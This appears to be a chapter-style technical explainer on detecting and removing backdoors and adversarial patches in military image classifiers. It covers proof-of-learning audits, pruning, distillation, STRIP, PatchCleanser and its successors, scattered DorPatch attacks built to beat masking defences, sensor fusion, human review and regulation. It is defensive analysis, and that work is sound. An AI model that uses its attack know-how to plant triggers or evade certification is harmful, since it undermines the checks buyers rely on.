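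Neither kind of evidence connects the data to the weights. In 2021, researchers proposed a way to do this called proof-of-learning. The supplier saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the settings and the order of the pictures. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks that the result matches the next saved set.

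The more intervals an auditor repeats, the more likely the check is to find a fake. Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the supplier faked 10 of them. An auditor who repeats 50 intervals has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. Repeating 300 raises the chance to about 97 per cent, but takes nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The match is never exact, because different graphics processors round long sums differently. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a supplier may be able to hide small changes among them.

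Even a perfect log proves only that certain data and code produced certain weights. If the data include pictures of tanks with yellow squares, labelled "wood rabbit", the log accurately records how the backdoor got in. A perfect log also doesn't rule out a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. Cryptographers have developed proofs of training that reveal nothing about the data, though they currently take far more computing than the training itself. These proofs suit a supplier that wants to keep its data secret, but they leave the buyer unable to check the pictures for yellow squares.

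### Removing a backdoor from the weights

A buyer who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may try to remove it blindly. The TrojAI programme scored such attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

Suppose a method cuts the attack success rate from 95 to 19 per cent, a reduction of 0.8, and accuracy falls from 90 to 81 per cent, so the network keeps 0.9 of its accuracy. The fidelity is the product of these two fractions, 0.72. For a clean network the first fraction counts as 1, so the fidelity measures only how much accuracy the network keeps after treatment.

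Fine-tuning continues the training on clean pictures. It can fail if the units that respond to a trigger, such as a yellow square, stay at zero on every clean picture. The gradient for the weights leading into and out of those units is then zero too, so fine-tuning doesn't change them. Pruning exploits this inactivity by deleting units that are rarely active on clean pictures. A builder can respond by making the trigger use units that the network also needs for ordinary objects. Reese and colleagues describe a combination of the two methods, called fine-pruning, and several stronger treatments. In one of these, SEAM, the defender retrains the network on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor, then restores the normal ability with a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

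Distillation replaces the purchased network with a student network trained to imitate it on clean pictures, like the students that some TrojAI teams used for comparison. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, called distillation "a pretty reliable mitigation" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. One version described by Reese and colleagues needs only 5 per cent of the clean training data. Distillation should work best against a trigger unrelated to anything else in the pictures. A backdoor that strengthens a natural weakness could pass to the student along with the normal behaviour.

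The programme's final report gives detailed results for a June 2024 test on image classifiers. The research company SRI compared simple pruning with two methods of its own, which do not change the classifier's weights. Both use a second network that compares the classifier's internal values for an incoming picture with its values for 300 clean pictures. One rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the internal values so the classifier can still give the right label.

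| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The report's text gives the last fidelity score as 0.94.) Pruning seriously damaged networks that had no backdoor. The correction method did far better, but SRI had trained its second network on the 288 example networks from the September 2022 round, using up to 20 marked pictures from each backdoored one. An ordinary buyer wouldn't have these. In a separate comparison, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the remaining attack success rate from 17.8 to 29.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 6 to 7 percentage points.

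Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can calculate the first factor of fidelity without the trigger, so a buyer who hasn't found one can measure only the accuracy the network kept. One partial check would be to plant a known trigger in a copy of the network, apply the treatment, and see whether that trigger still works. A good result would be encouraging, but the enemy's trigger might be of a different kind.

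### Blending each picture with others

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and check each picture as it arrives. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, relies on a strong trigger working on almost any picture. It blends the incoming picture, say of a tank, with many clean ones, such as a teapot or a dog, and runs each blend through the network. If the picture is ordinary, the labels vary and the probabilities are spread out. If it contains a trigger for "wood rabbit", the network still labels most blends "wood rabbit" with high confidence.

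STRIP measures the spread with entropy:

entropy = −(sum over labels of p × log₂ p).

A blend with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of about 1.49, while one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.16. The program averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the picture if the average is unusually low. The defender sets the threshold with clean pictures, perhaps so that it flags 1 per cent of them. With that setting, Gao and colleagues missed less than 1 per cent of marked pictures in tests on three small collections, which included handwritten digits and road signs.

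The check doesn't need access to the model's weights, and it could catch a trigger the first time the enemy uses it. It should also catch an adversarial patch that works on any picture. But it depends on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture, and a careful builder would make the yellow square work only on tanks. When the program blends the tank with a teapot, the tank may become too faint to activate the backdoor, and the labels would then vary as they do for a clean picture.

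In TrojAI, the company Peraton developed a more general version of this approach. It alters clean pictures in many ways, records how the network's outputs change, and rejects any incoming picture for which they change differently. Reese and colleagues report that it was more accurate when the defender assumed a particular kind of trigger, such as a colour filter instead of a polygon. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would therefore get less accurate results.

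### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

If a marking fits inside a small square, covering that square removes its effect. The defender doesn't know where the marking is, so *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tries masks at positions across the whole picture, in two rounds. The masks are large enough and overlap enough that at least one covers the marking completely, wherever it is.

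A recent application to road signs gives a small example. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, assumed a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a picture of 32 by 32. They used masks of 9 by 9 pixels, each 5 pixels from the next, in a grid of six by six. A patch that starts at pixel 7 of a row, for instance, ends at pixel 11, and the mask that runs from pixel 5 to pixel 13 covers it. The defence then works as follows:

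```
classify the picture under each of the 36 masks
if all 36 labels agree: output that label
for each mask whose label differs from the majority:
    add every mask in turn as a second mask
    if the label never changes: output that label
otherwise: output the majority label
```

Suppose a classifier labels an unmarked picture "tank" under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch that makes it output "wood rabbit". One of the 36 masks covers the patch. With that mask, the marked and unmarked pictures are identical, so the label is "tank". If all 36 labels agree, they must all be "tank". If "tank" is in the minority, the mask over the patch passes the second round, because the label stays "tank" whatever second mask the defender adds.

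A wrong label can't pass the second round, because when the program adds the mask that covers the patch, the picture is again identical to the unmarked one with two masks on it, and the label changes to "tank". If "tank" has the majority, no other label passes, so the program outputs "tank". The defence therefore gives the right label wherever the enemy puts the patch and whatever is on it.

To certify a picture in this way, the defender has to check every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, and adding the 36 single masks gives 666 classifications. In use, the defence can be much quicker because it stops after 36 classifications if they all agree.

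The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so it covers a planted yellow square as well as a computed patch, even if the enemy built the network and hid the backdoor with cryptography. The buyer needs an upper limit on the trigger's size and a classifier that recognises tanks when two parts of the picture are covered, but doesn't need the trigger or the weights. But the guarantee applies only to pictures that would pass the check without the marking. An army that photographs a marked tank has no unmarked version to check, so it has to estimate its protection from similar pictures.

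### How many pictures pass

A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every pair of masks. Saxena and colleagues found that certified accuracy on German road signs was 4.8 per cent for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 1.7 per cent for a smaller network. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. For the smaller network, a single mask near the edge caused about 3 per cent of errors, while each of the four central masks caused 50 to 59 per cent. None of the 651 speed limit signs was labelled correctly under every pair of masks.

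They then trained both networks on pictures with random pairs of masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.5 per cent for the smaller network. They also tested the networks on actual patches computed to produce any wrong label. With PatchCleanser, the normally trained ResNet-50 labelled 74.6 per cent of the patched signs correctly, slightly fewer than the 76.6 per cent with no defence. With the new training and PatchCleanser, it labelled 85.7 per cent correctly. They trained each network only once and didn't print any patches, but the gains are too large to be due to chance. A buyer can't expect much protection from just adding the masks to a finished classifier.

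Results on ImageNet are better, since most objects are recognisable with a part missing. The table compares recent methods against a square patch covering about 2 per cent of the picture, using figures from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

| Method | Accuracy, unmarked pictures | Certified accuracy |
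|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, with ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask, with a vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

CertMask uses a single round of masking, so the number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. In the version used for the table, six masks cover each possible position of the patch. If all the labels agree, the program outputs that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it outputs that one, on the reasoning that it came from the six masks covering the patch. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

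Single-round masking is faster for masks of a given size, but these masks are small and there are many of them. For a patch 32 pixels wide and masks 48 pixels wide, the formula in *CertMask* gives

(3 × 224 / 16) × (2 × 224 / 16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks,

which is more than PatchCleanser's 666 classifications. PatchCleanser with masks this small would need 144 of them and 10,440 classifications. The small masks hide less of the object, which may account for some of the higher accuracy.

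The guarantee also seems to have a gap. The four theorems in *CertMask* concern how the masks cover the patch, but coverage alone doesn't ensure that the voting rule outputs the right label. Suppose six masks cover the patch and the classifier gives "tank" under each. Under the other 1,170 masks, the patch produces "wood rabbit" 1,169 times and fails once, giving a seventh "tank". No label appears exactly six times, so the program outputs the majority label, "wood rabbit". Unless a further condition rules this out, the 75.5 per cent isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's figure, which rests on a complete proof.

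Zhou and colleagues address whether the label of the picture now in front of the camera is safe, even if that picture already carries a patch. PatchCleanser can't certify a picture whose patch fools the bare classifier, because the mask that covers the patch produces a different label, and certification requires the labels to agree. MRCert uses up to four masks at once, in a sequence that first looks for one patch and then allows for a second. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, with patches 16 pixels wide, it certified the correct label for 35.1 per cent of those on which the patch had fooled the classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. MRCert's certified accuracy on unmarked pictures is lower, however, as the table shows. Checking all of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each, which is too slow for live video.

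### Patches in many pieces

PatchCleanser's proof assumes one compact patch, but an attacker can paint several separate marks. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) spreads its pattern over the picture in small squares of 7 by 7 pixels. A pattern that covers 3 per cent of a 224-by-224 picture has about 31 such squares, so no mask of a practical size can cover them all.

Scattering the pattern isn't enough by itself. When He and colleagues tested the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, with 3 per cent of the picture covered, PatchCleanser restored accuracy from 0 to between 56 and 63 per cent, because covering a few of the stickers often spoiled the effect of the rest. At each step in computing its pattern, DorPatch therefore makes 128 copies of the picture, blacks out different random areas in each, and improves the pattern's average effect on them. This is much like averaging over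 camera views, and the resulting pattern still works when a mask removes some of it. Without the blackouts, accuracy under PatchCleanser rose to between 87 and 90 per cent.

In targeted attacks on ImageNet pictures, with the same 3 per cent covered, DorPatch produced the chosen label 91.0 per cent of the time. The rate was the same with and without PatchCleanser, for each of three mask sizes. The attack used the classifier's weights but no information about the defence. In 22 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the mask size, the classifier gave the same wrong label under every pair of masks, so a user who took agreement as proof of safety would have trusted that label.

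They also printed two pictures of street signs, attached printed pieces covering 12 per cent of the picture, and filmed them from 0.4 and 0.7 metres. With PatchCleanser in use, the classifier labelled at most 2.4 per cent of 1,000 frames correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success, however, and the camera was very close. On the 7-metre tank that spans 100 pixels, each small square would be half a metre wide, and the whole pattern, at 3 per cent of the picture, would need about 7 square metres of paint. A crew could paint that, but nobody has tested whether such a pattern would still work at a distance or after exposure to weather.

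PatchCleanser's theorem still holds, since the attack is outside its assumptions. A defender could try to widen those assumptions by using several masks at once, but the number of classifications needed rises very quickly. With 36 mask positions, certifying one picture takes about 198,000 classifications against two separate patches and about 25 million against three. A version with two masks and a single round needs fewer classifications, but it raised accuracy under DorPatch only from 10.2 to 16.3 per cent. Certified accuracy also falls when the defender has to cover more of the object. According to Zhou and colleagues, a classifier could certify 38.7 per cent of ImageNet pictures against two patches 16 pixels wide, and 15.6 per cent against two 32 pixels wide.

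In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) gave up the guarantee and tried to filter the patches out. Their program replaces each pixel with a kind of weighted median of its surroundings before a vision transformer classifies the picture. It labelled 46.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with four patches in the corners, each covering 1 per cent of the picture. They tested it against one existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the filter could compute a pattern to get through it. A median filter would also do little to a large yellow square, because most of its pixels have yellow neighbours.

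A builder who expects masks can also plan for them by having the same yellow square painted on the turret, the hull and each side of the tank, so that some squares would stay visible under any pair of masks. The masks still make the enemy's task harder, because the crew has to paint more squares and an observer has more squares to notice.

### Other sensors and human checks

A thermal camera gives the defender a second view that yellow paint may hardly affect. Suppose that the marking hides a tank from the ordinary classifier 90 per cent of the time, and that a classifier for thermal pictures misses 20 per cent of tanks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the tank in

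0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent

of cases. The army has to raise an alarm when either one reports a tank, so it also gets the false alarms of both. The mistakes won't be independent if the same supplier built both classifiers, since it could have planted a backdoor in each. Buying the second one elsewhere removes that risk. Two ordinary-light classifiers from different suppliers would also help against a planted trigger, but less against a computed patch, which may transfer.

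People are hard to fool with a yellow square, so a human check can catch the classifier's mistakes, but only in the pictures the person sees. An operator who confirms the software's targets, as with the drones described earlier, protects a civilian car that the classifier mistakes for a tank. The operator can't catch the error when the classifier mistakes a tank for a rabbit, because the software never shows them that picture.

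Somebody therefore has to look at pictures that the software has discarded. Random sampling alone is weak. If a tank appears in 20 of 10,000 discarded pictures and an analyst looks at 100 chosen at random, the chance of seeing it is only about 18 per cent. The army can do better by choosing the pictures on which its checks disagree: those that STRIP flags, those whose label changes under a mask, and those where a vehicle is detected in the thermal image but not in the ordinary one. Reese and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which a fast filter sets suspicious pictures aside and a slower, more accurate method examines them later. An analyst who finds one tank labelled "wood rabbit" also gives the auditor a picture with the trigger in it, which the search of the weights couldn't provide.

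### What official bodies ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article sets no figure for certified accuracy or for the success rate of a patch. Its clause on resilience is about unauthorised third parties, which fits a poisoned data set better than a supplier who plants the backdoor. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the army's drones.

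NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary. It describes known defences and their limits, and gives buyers and suppliers common names for attacks, so a contract could use those names to specify which attacks a supplier must test for. It isn't a standard that a classifier can pass or fail.

In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions. Such a team can test the whole system, including its cameras, software and operators, whereas most of the experiments on patches and backdoors tested only a network. The team would be well placed to find that a patch fails at 50 metres or that an operator never sees the discarded pictures. It is less likely to find a secret trigger, because it would have to guess it like any other auditor.

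TrojAI's recommendations come closest to addressing a classifier built by an enemy. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before they go into critical systems. They think no single safeguard is enough, and recommend combining careful choice of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like to see an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, like the American organisation that tests electrical products for safety. A government could then have a classifier examined before buying it. To do this well, the laboratory would need the weights, the training data and the code as well as the finished product, so the buyer would have to write access to them into the contract before the supplier starts work.
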